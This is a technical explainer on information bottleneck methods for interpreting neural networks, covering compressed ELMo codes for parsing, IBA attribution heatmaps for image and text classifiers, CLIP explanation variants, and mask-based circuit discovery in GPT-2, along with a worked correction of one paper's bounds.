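X is the sequence of ELMo vectors, which stay frozen throughout. A small network with one hidden layer, the encoder, takes one word's vector and outputs a probability distribution. The word's code, Tᵢ, is a random draw from that distribution. A parser then has to reconstruct the tree from the codes alone. The encoder and the parser learn together, and the objective to minimise is

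β I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

In this section, β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β keeps less information. In practice, training uses the variational bounds on both terms, with the parser as the decoder.

The code Tᵢ has two versions. In the continuous version, Tᵢ is a vector of 5 to 512 numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation the encoder computes. In the discrete version, Tᵢ is one of 32, 64 or 128 tags, and the encoder computes a probability for each. A tag from a set of 64 can carry at most 6 bits.

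Li and Eisner worried that a code might describe the wrong word. ELMo's vector for one word can contain information about the next, which might help a parser, but a code that kept this information would no longer be a tag for its own word. They therefore added a penalty, with weight γ, on I(Tᵢ;X|X̂ᵢ), where X̂ᵢ is the word's layer-0 vector. This is the information Tᵢ contains about the sentence beyond what the word alone provides. To compute it, they trained a second encoder to predict the distribution of Tᵢ from X̂ᵢ, and penalised the KL divergence between the two encoders' distributions. If the context shows that "run" is a noun, for example, the distributions differ and the penalty is larger.

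The extra term made little difference for ELMo. Even with γ at zero, a code contained only about 3.5 nats of contextual information, out of about 50 in total. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true share is uncertain.

### The cost of one dimension

Suppose the encoder gives one dimension of a word's code a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prior is a standard normal. The penalty is

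½(2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats,

or 3.34 bits. The distance of the mean from zero accounts for 2 nats of this, and the narrow spread for the other 0.32. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 costs nothing, because it is the same noise whatever the word is. Training pushes every dimension towards that state unless the parser gains enough from it to justify the cost.

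The balance can differ from word to word. Li and Eisner suggest that a parser may need only the part of speech of an adjective but the exact identity of a preposition. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor measure of how much information a code holds. At the same I(X;T), codes with 5 dimensions worked about as well as codes with 256.

Li and Eisner also let the prior's mean and spread adjust during training, which tightens the upper bound on the information kept. For example, a dimension might record a yes-or-no property, with a mean of +2 for half the words and −2 for the rest, and a standard deviation of 0.5 around each mean. This dimension holds almost exactly 1 bit. The bound is 3.34 bits with a standard normal prior and 2.04 bits with the best Gaussian prior, which has mean 0 and variance 4.25.

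### Parsing scores

The experiments covered nine languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with annotated parses. The table gives the percentage of words for which the parser, using ELMo's layer 1, found both the right link and the right label. "PCA" keeps the 256 directions in which the vectors vary most, without regard to parsing. The "noise-free" encoder is the continuous bottleneck with its noise set to zero. The last two columns compare the discrete bottleneck, which has 64 tags, with at most 17 annotated part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb.

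| Language | Uncompressed | PCA | Noise-free | Continuous bottleneck | Part-of-speech tags | Discrete bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| Chinese | 70.9 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 51.0 | 59.1 |
| English | 82.4 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| French | 78.4 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Hindi | 87.0 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
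| Italian | 86.3 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| Portuguese | 81.3 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 71.0 |
| Russian | 78.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| Average | 80.1 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Li and Eisner count the continuous bottleneck as best in eight of the nine languages, but its lead over the noise-free encoder is not statistically significant in Spanish and Italian, which leaves six clear wins. On average, the bottleneck gains 2.5 points over uncompressed vectors and the noise-free encoder gains 1.5, so most of the benefit comes from learning a smaller, task-specific representation, and the penalty on information adds about one point. Discarding information can help because the treebanks are small, between 98,000 and 549,000 words, and a parser given all 1,024 numbers can fit accidental patterns in them.

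The discrete tags beat the part-of-speech tags in six languages and were significantly worse only in Portuguese. The comparison is not quite even, because 64 discrete tags can carry more information than 17 part-of-speech tags. Li and Eisner chose β so that both kinds of tag had about the same entropy once the word's vector was known, but this equalises only how random the tags are.

### What the codes kept and lost

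Neither ELMo nor the bottleneck was trained on part-of-speech tags, yet the codes came to resemble them. In two-dimensional plots of the uncompressed vectors, the parts of speech form groups with blurred edges. At β = 0.001 the continuous codes form clear clusters that mostly match the parts of speech, and at β = 1 this structure is largely gone. Common and proper nouns overlap even at β = 0.001. They can fill the same places in a sentence, so distinguishing them does little to help the parser.

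Lowering β gradually during training shows which distinctions matter most to the parser. At first every word has the same distribution over tags. The first splits separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into clusters. Later splits produce much finer groups, such as "his" and "my" in one cluster and "I" and "they" in another.

With 64 tags and β = 0.001, the discrete codes kept on average 71% of the information in the part-of-speech tags. The missing 29% was probably available in ELMo's vectors, since in the English treebank the word alone removes about 91% of the uncertainty about its part of speech, though rare words make this figure somewhat too high. Prediction of part of speech on new text was best at β = 0.01. Weaker compression led to overfitting, and stronger compression removed the part-of-speech information.

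To check whether the codes had lost the words' meanings, Li and Eisner trained a classifier to recover each word's stem from its continuous code. "Player" and "buyer" behave alike grammatically, so a purely grammatical code should not reveal "play" or "buy". With light compression, the classifier was wrong for fewer than 15% of English words. At β = 0.01, it was wrong for 66% of them when the codes came from ELMo's layer 1 and 89% when they came from layer 2. A classifier could still separate transitive from intransitive verbs with 87% accuracy, even when the codes were moderately compressed.

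Compression removes only part of the meaning, since a third of the stems could still be identified from the layer-1 codes. Some of these may be words such as "of", whose identity is useful for parsing. The stem is also only a rough proxy for meaning. Even if a noun can't be identified from its code, the code could still contain the information that the noun refers to a person.

### What a parser can use and what the model uses

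ELMo was trained to predict words, but Li and Eisner chose parsing as the target for their compression. They trained a new parser to read the codes and never fed the codes back into ELMo to see whether it could still predict words. Their result shows that ELMo's vectors contain grammatical information in a form that a trained parser can use, but not that ELMo uses this information itself or could do without the discarded stems. The stems of the previous words are surely among the most useful information for predicting the next word. Li and Eisner point out that with sentiment as the target, the same method should discard most of the syntax.

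Finding out what information a model uses requires intervening on it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the model's own task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the outcome as showing that how well a classifier can extract a property need not correlate with how important the property is to that task.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, showed that information can be decodable from a model's activations without the model relying on it, using a task where the right answer is known. They trained small two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. They could decode the nesting depth from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted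 and true depth in the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the model's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about 1 point.

Even this doesn't quite prove that the model ignores depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors from which the model computes its attention, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where it attends. A null result from one intervention may mean only that the model had already used the information, or that it uses the information somewhere the intervention didn't reach.

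The gap also appears for syntax in large models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested sentences like "Mary promised John to leave", where the reader must work out that Mary is the one leaving. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a trained classifier recovered the right person from the activations every time, but the model itself answered correctly in only 79% of cases. A bottleneck trained to predict the right person would presumably keep this information too, although the model often fails to use it.

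### Later bottlenecks on pretrained models

The closest successor to Li and Eisner's method works on speech. In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (2024), Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues trained a bottleneck to predict the transcript from the frozen activations of models such as Wav2Vec2, which turn recorded speech into vectors. They then trained a second bottleneck to predict the speaker's emotion or identity, with the first bottleneck's output already supplied, so that encoding the words again would not help the prediction.

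In the large Wav2Vec2 model fine-tuned for transcription, classifiers identified the speaker among 24 people with 98% accuracy from the original activations. Accuracy fell to 6% with the transcript code, close to the 4% expected from guessing, while the word error rate hardly changed (15% against 14%). Accuracy was 27% with the emotion code and 100% with the code trained for speaker identity. The penalty on information kept the transcript and acoustic codes separate, since they overlapped without it.

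Work on language models has tried several other targets. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025) uses the next token, though it also trains the surrounding layers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses human preferences between answers. In *VIB-Probe*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compressed the outputs of every attention head in models that describe images, using a label for hallucinated content as the target. On image captions, their detector ranked a hallucinated example above a sound one 75% of the time, against 73% for the best alternative. They also found the heads that most influenced the detector's score, weakened them and generated the token again. Regenerating the token tests the model itself rather than only the detector, and they report fewer hallucinations.

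*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) puts the compressed code back into the language model. It aimed to stop models from reciting copyrighted books by inserting a trainable block with a bottleneck between the last layer of a frozen model and the output layer that turns activations into token probabilities. *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) had already added this kind of bottleneck to pretrained models to improve summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text. El Zein and colleagues trained their block to predict the next token in a collection of reasoning exercises and, for comparison, trained an ordinary transformer layer in the same position.

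They then gave the models the beginnings of passages from books and counted the passages that each model had at least a 0.1% probability of continuing word for word. For *Animal Farm*, the count for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1,506 to 502 with the ordinary layer and to 106 with the bottleneck. The bottleneck's advantage was much smaller for some other books, such as *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, where the counts were 262, 129 and 126. With the bottleneck, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 64.0 to 59.8, almost the same as with the ordinary layer. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed.

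Here the bottleneck removed information that the model used, since it could recite the passages without the block. That information was irrelevant only to the target El Zein and colleagues had chosen. The compression penalty also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone from the code, because the block adds noise only during training. After training, the block passes on the means of its distributions, which can hold more information than the noisy samples that the penalty limits. The frozen weights also still contain the passages, so anyone with the weights can remove the block and recover them.

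## Adding noise to activations to find which image regions matter

Li and Eisner trained a new parser to read their compressed codes, so their results could not show which information ELMo itself used. Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) instead sends compressed activations back through the original network. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow* (2020). As an attribution method, IBA scores how important each part of an input is to the output.

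IBA replaces as much of one layer's activity with noise as it can while the classifier still classifies the image correctly. Regions where noise doesn't affect the result score near zero, and regions that have to stay intact score high. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree scored almost nothing.

### The noise mask

The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout. Let R be one activation at the chosen layer, and let μ and σ be its mean and standard deviation over many images. The bottleneck replaces R with

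T = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes intact, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The noise has the activation's usual mean and spread because the later layers learned to work with inputs of that size, and might fail on anything else for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

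To choose the mask, one minimises

cross-entropy + β × (total information cost).

The cross-entropy measures how well the classifier predicts the target class from T. As in Li and Eisner, β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β lets less information through.

### The cost of one activation

The information cost is the upper bound that Alemi and colleagues used, here with a Gaussian prior of mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given image, R is fixed, so T is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ.

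Subtracting μ and dividing by σ turns the prior into a standard normal. T then has mean λr and standard deviation 1 − λ, where r = (R − μ)/σ is the standardised activation. With these values, the formula for a standard normal prior gives the cost of one activation:

½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − ln(1 − λ)²] nats.

The table gives this cost in bits.

| λ | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
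| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 6.63 | 12.29 |

The penalty grows without limit as λ nears 1 and the noise vanishes. It is larger for unusual activations than for typical ones, but it applies even to an activation exactly at its mean (r = 0), since we can tell from a T with little noise that the activation was average and not extreme.

To draw the heatmap, Schulz and colleagues add up the information that remains in all the activations at each position in the layer after noise is added, then stretch the result to the size of the image.

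### One mask per image, or a network that predicts masks

The recommended version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, fits a new mask to every image. Each mask value λ starts at about 0.993, so the network behaves almost normally at first. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask in ten steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, so the classifier runs 100 times in total. The mask tends to develop a grid pattern because some layers skip positions in their input, but slight blurring during fitting prevents this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, lists the method as requiring one full optimisation per explanation.

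The Readout Bottleneck avoids optimising a mask for each new image by training a second, small network on the whole training set to predict the mask. The image first passes through the classifier without noise. The small network takes activations from several depths as input, including layers after the bottleneck, and outputs a λ for each activation. The image then passes through the classifier again with the noise added.

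A trained mask predictor can pass information to the classifier through the mask itself. Suppose the target depends only on whether a shape is red or blue. The predictor could delete the colour from red shapes and keep it in blue ones, and a classifier trained alongside it could learn that a missing colour means red. The prediction would always be right, yet colour would look unimportant for every red shape. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that such solutions exist, though training may not find them. IBA is less exposed to this problem because its classifier is frozen and cannot learn to decode the mask. However, the readout network has access to the later layers, so it may produce a mask that pushes the classifier towards an answer those layers have already computed.

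### Tests on two image classifiers

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard networks trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They used three metrics and report that IBA was best in five of the six combinations of network and metric.

The first metric, degradation, splits the image into tiles and replaces them one by one with a constant colour. One run replaces the highest-scored tiles first, and another replaces the lowest-scored first. With a good heatmap, the class probability falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, and the score is the area between the two curves. The second metric uses images with a hand-drawn box around the object. If the box contains n pixels, the metric is the share of the n highest-scored pixels that fall inside it. The table shows results for some of the methods, using 14×14-pixel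 tiles for degradation. All the listed baselines except random scores use gradients or modified gradients.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
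| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | 0.467 | – | 0.441 |
| IBA, one mask per image | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, readout network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The exception was degradation on ResNet-50, where Guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with 14×14 tiles and slightly behind with 8×8 tiles. The third metric, Sensitivity-n, blanks out n randomly chosen pixels and checks whether their total score predicts the drop in the classifier's output. The per-image version did best on both networks for n above about 2,000. For small n, a much simpler method was almost perfect. It covers one patch at a time and records the drop in output, so it measures nearly the same thing as the metric.

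IBA's large lead on bounding boxes is the weakest evidence that its explanations are accurate. A classifier might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, and an accurate heatmap would then score badly because it highlights pixels outside the box. The degradation test measures accuracy more directly, but IBA's lead there is small, and Schulz and colleagues searched for the IBA settings that gave the best degradation score while leaving the baselines at their recommended settings.

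They also replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. A heatmap that explains the network should change when its weights change. IBA's heatmaps changed clearly, while those of two baselines, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even with much of the network randomised.

### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues claim that if a region scores zero bits, the network does not need it for the prediction. The calculation behind the score assumes that activations are Gaussian and independent of one another, which is not true in general. Suppose two Gaussian activations are exact copies and λ is 0.5 for both. The calculation gives an average of 0.64 bits for each, or 1.28 in total, but the two noisy versions together contain only 0.79 bits of information about their shared value.

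Errors of this kind can only make the average information estimate too high, so they do not undermine the claim about zero. The formula gives zero only at λ = 0, where T is pure noise regardless of how the activation is distributed. The assumption does affect scores above zero, which are upper bounds and may be far too high. In ResNet-50, the chosen layer has about 400,000 activations, and even at the recommended β the estimated total is at least tens of thousands of bits, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits.

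The guarantee is also less safe for regions that score *close* to zero, which the abstract includes. An activation with r = 1 and λ = 0.1 scores only 0.02 bits, but 10,000 such activations could together carry up to about 220 bits, more than enough to identify the class. To check that they don't matter, one would have to set λ to exactly zero for all of them and run the classifier again.

Even a true zero shows only that the network can do without a region. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use that region when no noise is added. If a photograph contains two dogs, either may be enough for the label "dog", and the bottleneck may delete one of them to save bits. The deleted dog would score zero although it contributed to the original prediction. Likewise, a zero score for the locomotive would show that the tracks were sufficient, but not whether the network normally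 uses the locomotive too.

A position in the layer also doesn't correspond exactly to one patch of the image. Each activation in the middle of a network depends on a fairly wide area of pixels, so neighbouring activations can still carry information about a patch after the bottleneck has replaced the activations directly above it. The guarantee therefore applies to the activations, and holds only approximately for the pixels when the heatmap is stretched over the image.

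The choice of Y causes a more serious difficulty. An appendix to *Restricting the Flow* compares ResNet-50's accuracy with and without the bottleneck. In the table, k is the number of activations in the layer, and the average cost is per activation, relative to its value before the mask is fitted.

| β | Average cost, mask per image | Accuracy, mask per image | Accuracy, readout network |
|---|---|---|---|
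| No bottleneck | – | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.1/k | 21% | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 10% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 4% | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 1% | 42.7% | 30.2% |

At the recommended setting of 10/k, the per-image mask raised accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%, because it was fitted with the correct label as the target and could remove evidence for other classes. So for at least 22% of the images, the network originally gave a wrong answer, and the heatmap shows how it could have given the right one. Explaining a mistake requires using the network's own prediction as the target. Even then, the mask may remove evidence against that prediction and make the prediction look more certain than it was.

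The readout network's results are a fairer test of whether the removed information was needed, because the network has no access to the label when it processes a new image. At 10/k, accuracy fell by ten percentage points, so some of the removed information was needed.

### From hidden layers to pixels and words

The stretched heatmaps are blurry, and moving the bottleneck closer to the image doesn't solve this. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed that the Gaussian prior fits early layers badly. The penalty on information is then much too high, and the bottleneck deletes regions that the classifier needs. As they moved IBA towards the first layer of VGG-16, a broom gradually disappeared from the heatmap for the label "broom".

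Their version, InputIBA, fits a mask to the pixels themselves in three stages. It first fits an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer, where the prior is more accurate. It then looks for a pixel mask g that makes noisy versions of the image produce similar activations at that layer. Finally it fits a second pixel mask, m, that preserves the prediction, with g built into the prior. The cost of a pixel with standardised value r is

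ln[(1 − gm)/(1 − m)] + [(1 − m)² + r²m²(1 − g)²] / [2(1 − gm)²] − ½ nats.

If g is 0, this reduces to the IBA penalty, which is 3.19 bits for a pixel with r = 1 and m = 0.9. For the same pixel, the penalty falls to 0.57 bits if g is 0.9, and to zero if g is 1. The final mask can therefore keep a pixel with little penalty if the deep layer needed it.

This improves the maps, but the average number of bits is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the mutual information. The proof of that bound requires one prior for all images, and here the prior depends on the image being explained. A mask value of zero still means that only noise passes. Zhang and colleagues also keep the independence assumption, though they concede that a better approximation would drop it.

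One test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs measured how much of the heatmap's weight fell inside the object's bounding box, at many thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356. Another test deleted pixels in order of importance and averaged the class probability over the whole process. The average was 0.045 with InputIBA's ranking and 0.090 with IBA's, where lower is better. Inserting pixels in the same order gave almost identical results, 0.710 for InputIBA and 0.713 for IBA. A heatmap took 24 seconds on one graphics card.

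InputIBA also works on networks without a spatial layout. On a recurrent network that classified film reviews, ordinary IBA gave high scores to every word in an example, while InputIBA picked out plausible words.

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) had already applied IBA to text in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, using BERT, a transformer that reads a whole passage at once. They wanted an alternative to gradient methods, which earlier work had found to miss some of the relevant information. The mask and the formula for estimating how much information passes through it are the same as for images. A token's score is the sum of these estimates over all the activations at its position.

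To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens from the input and ran the original BERT without a bottleneck. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the target class. LIME fits a simple model to BERT's outputs on altered versions of the text.

| Task | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
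| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| The same, unfamiliar genres (MNLI, mismatched) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| The same, small dataset (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

IBA did best everywhere except on news topics. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because memory limits led Jiang and colleagues to run LIME with only 100 altered texts and integrated gradients with only 10 steps. The choice of layer also mattered a good deal. On film reviews, the bottleneck worked best after layers 1, 8 and 9 of BERT's twelve. By layer 9, the vector at each position contains information from other words, so a high score for "never" may partly reflect the words around it.

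### How far explanations depend on β

Heavier compression removes more of the image, and eventually the prediction fails. For one photograph, ResNet-50's probability for the correct class was 0.97 at β = 1/k, 0.95 at 10/k, 0.65 at 100/k and zero at 1000/k, where the heatmap was uniform. Across ImageNet, the ranking of regions was fairly stable over part of this range, with ResNet-50 bounding-box scores of 0.606 at 1/k, 0.620 at 10/k and 0.574 at 100/k.

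The number of bits was far less stable. Raising β from 1/k to 10/k reduced the average by 60%, and raising it to 100/k reduced the remainder by 81%. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute unit that allows comparisons between regions, images and models. Such comparisons make sense only when β and the layer are the same. Even then, a layer with more activations, or one that fits the prior less well, may have a higher number of bits for that reason alone.

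The dependence on β became a larger issue when researchers applied IBA to models that match images with text. CLIP, the usual example, turns an image and a caption into two vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduced M2IB to explain such models without class labels. M2IB uses the caption's vector as Y when it explains the image, and the image's vector when it explains the caption. The image and the caption each have their own mask, and each needs its own choice of β, noise level and layer.

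Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that changing β can give entirely different explanations and that random noise makes the results vary between runs. They also object that the information term is never negative, so it cannot mark evidence against a match, and that it does not directly measure how much each feature contributes to the match.

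The alternative, NIB, has no β. It multiplies every activation z at the chosen layer by the same number λ and lowers λ from 1 to 0, while the noise shrinks to zero. At each value of λ, it computes the gradient of the image-text match with respect to each activation and multiplies it by z. An activation's score is the average of these products over the whole range of λ. The scores add up to the difference between the match with the layer intact and the match with the layer set to zero. An activation that lowers the match gets a negative score.

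This is a reasonable attribution method, but hard to regard as an information bottleneck. Without noise, multiplying every activation by 0.5 is invertible, so the mutual information stays the same until λ reaches zero. The method computes integrated gradients, one of the baselines in the 2020 tests, at a hidden layer with an all-zero starting point. Its scores are in units of image-text similarity, not bits, so the claim about regions with zero bits no longer applies.

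Zhu and colleagues tested NIB on CLIP with three datasets. "Drop" measures how much the match weakens when only the highly scored features remain, so lower is better. "Increase" is the percentage of cases in which removing the other features strengthens the match, so higher is better. The "Best other method" column gives the best result among six other methods.

| Dataset | Measure | M2IB | Best other method | NIB |
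|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | Image drop | 1.117 | 1.420 | 0.944 |
| | Image increase | 39.3 | 33.7 | 42.5 |
| | Text drop | 1.706 | 0.800 | 0.271 |
| | Text increase | 37.4 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | Image drop | 1.162 | 1.001 | 0.901 |
| | Image increase | 49.4 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| | Text drop | 2.602 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
| | Text increase | 25.4 | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| Flickr8k | Image drop | 1.473 | 2.621 | 1.450 |
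| | Image increase | 28.1 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| | Text drop | 2.078 | 0.891 | 0.456 |
| | Text increase | 34.7 | 46.4 | 55.3 |

NIB had the best result, or tied for it, in ten of the twelve comparisons. Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement over existing methods of 9% for images and 58.83% for text. NIB processed 1.6 to 2.4 examples per second, two to three times as many as M2IB.

Even without β, the results still depended on other settings. With the bottleneck at layer 9 of CLIP, the text drop on ImageNet was 0.419, but at layer 6 it was 2.421, hardly better than M2IB. For images, layer 3 gave a better drop than layer 9 (0.689 against 0.901). The results also depended on the number of steps used to approximate the average over λ. More steps should bring the scores closer to their exact values, yet the text drop on Flickr8k worsened from 0.377 with 5 steps to 0.833 with 20. The 20-step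 score is still far better than M2IB's but only a little better than that of the best other method, so part of NIB's advantage on text seems to come from a coarse approximation.

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, keep β and address a different fault. When a caption does not describe the image, M2IB still searches for regions that preserve information about the caption, so it highlights something anyway. Such mismatches may be common, as they cite a finding that more than half of the clips in large video datasets have captions that do not fit. They train an additional network to estimate how unreliable each pair is. For an unreliable pair, their method gives less weight to preserving the match and adds stronger noise. In their example, the heatmap for a mismatched caption is nearly blank.

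A blank map makes sense if the goal is to find which part of the image the caption describes. But CLIP also computes a similarity for mismatched pairs, and it is sometimes high. An engineer investigating why CLIP matched a photograph with the wrong caption needs to see the features responsible, and a blank map would hide them.

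## Finding circuits in GPT-2 with an information bottleneck

IBA shows which positions in one layer a prediction depends on, but not how the network computes its answer from the activations there. To study that computation, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task. They describe it as a graph whose nodes, in a transformer, are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. An edge connects two components when the output of one is part of the input to the other. Researchers can use IBA's idea to search for circuits by placing noise masks on these nodes or edges.

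### How patching finds a circuit

The best-known example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this with a circuit of 28 of its 144 attention heads, grouped into 7 classes. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* summarises the main roles. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, which steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

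Much of the evidence for circuits like this comes from activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, for example with different names. A third run uses the original prompt again, but replaces the activation of one component with its value from the corrupted run. The component's effect is

M(original run) − M(run with the replacement),

where M measures how well the model does the task. Here M is usually the logit difference, which is the score the model gives to "Mary" before converting scores to probabilities, minus the score for "John". If replacing one head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the head's effect is 3. Path patching does the same for a single edge.

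ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the search by starting at the output and working backwards through the graph, patching one edge at a time (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If M changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and tests the edges that lead into it. The method runs the model separately for every edge, and the result can depend on the order of the tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the original and corrupted activations by the gradient of M. The estimate can be poor where the output does not respond linearly to changes in the activations.

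### Masks on every head or edge

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) object that patching treats components as independent when they work together, and that it needs new corrupted prompts for each task. Their method, *IBCircuit*, instead trains one set of masks for the whole network. The node version mixes each attention head's output with Gaussian noise in the same way as IBA, taking the noise's mean and standard deviation from a batch of prompts. Unlike IBA, IBCircuit fits one mask to all the prompts for a task and gives each head a single λ, so it cannot keep one part of a head's output and discard another.

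Noise enters at every layer, so later heads receive noisy outputs from earlier ones. Keeping only the name movers would not preserve the answer, because they depend on the S-inhibition heads.

In the edge version, every connection has its own λ, so one later component can receive a head's output intact while another receives mostly noise. The MLPs and token embeddings, which the node version leaves unchanged, also count as sources.

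Training minimises

average of KL[full model's output ‖ masked model's output] + β × information cost.

As in IBA, a larger weight β keeps less information (the paper's experiments use the symbol α for this weight). The relevance target is the model's own output distribution, including its mistakes, whereas Schulz and colleagues used the correct label for images.

After training, Bian and colleagues keep a chosen number of components with the highest λ and discard the rest, which turns a gradual mask into an all-or-nothing choice. A head with λ = 0.6 may be restored to full strength and a head with λ = 0.4 may be removed, although the masked model used a weakened version of both. To test the resulting circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from corrupted prompts. IBCircuit therefore still needs corrupted prompts for evaluation, though not for training.

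### Checking the mathematics

Bian and colleagues present both parts of the loss as bounds on mutual information. Both bounds are wrong as printed in the February 2026 version of the paper, but they are easy to fix.

Let T be the noisy activations of the masked network (the paper writes C), and let H(y) be the entropy of the full model's output distribution for one prompt. The printed lower bound is

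I(T;Y) ≥ − average of (KL + H(y)).

KL divergences and entropies are never negative, so the right-hand side is never positive. Mutual information is also never negative, so the inequality holds for every circuit, even an empty one, and doesn't indicate how much information T contains about the output.

The missing term is H(Y), the entropy of the output over all prompts, which Alemi and colleagues include in their bound. H(Y) minus the average of H(y) is I(X;Y), so restoring it gives

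I(T;Y) ≥ I(X;Y) − average KL.

This means that the masked network loses no more information about the model's output than the average KL divergence between the two outputs. For example, suppose the answer is one of 100 equally common names and the model is always certain. If the masked network gives exactly the same outputs, the repaired bound is 6.64 bits, which is all the information in the answer, while the printed bound is zero. The difference doesn't affect training, because I(X;Y) does not depend on the mask.

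The second mistake is in the information cost. The cost of a single component has the same formula as in IBA and is correct. The error comes when the paper adds up the components. It defines

A = −(sum of 1 − λ over all components)

and replaces the sum of the logarithms of 1 − λ with the logarithm of A. Since A is negative whenever there is any noise, that logarithm does not exist.

The printed formula would still be wrong without the minus sign, because it takes the logarithm of a sum instead of the sum of the logarithms. It also uses squares of sums instead of sums of squares. If all 144 heads have λ = 0, so that only noise passes, the correct cost is zero, but the printed formula with the sign changed gives an average of about 72 nats per head. The terms containing A are smallest when the values of 1 − λ add up to 1 across all 144 heads, which would leave almost every head intact, so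 the penalty would discourage compression.

The experiments almost certainly used a different formula from the printed one. Bian and colleagues report that a larger β gave a lower average λ after the same number of training steps, and a larger KL divergence from the full model. Of the two formulas, only the correct one would have this effect.

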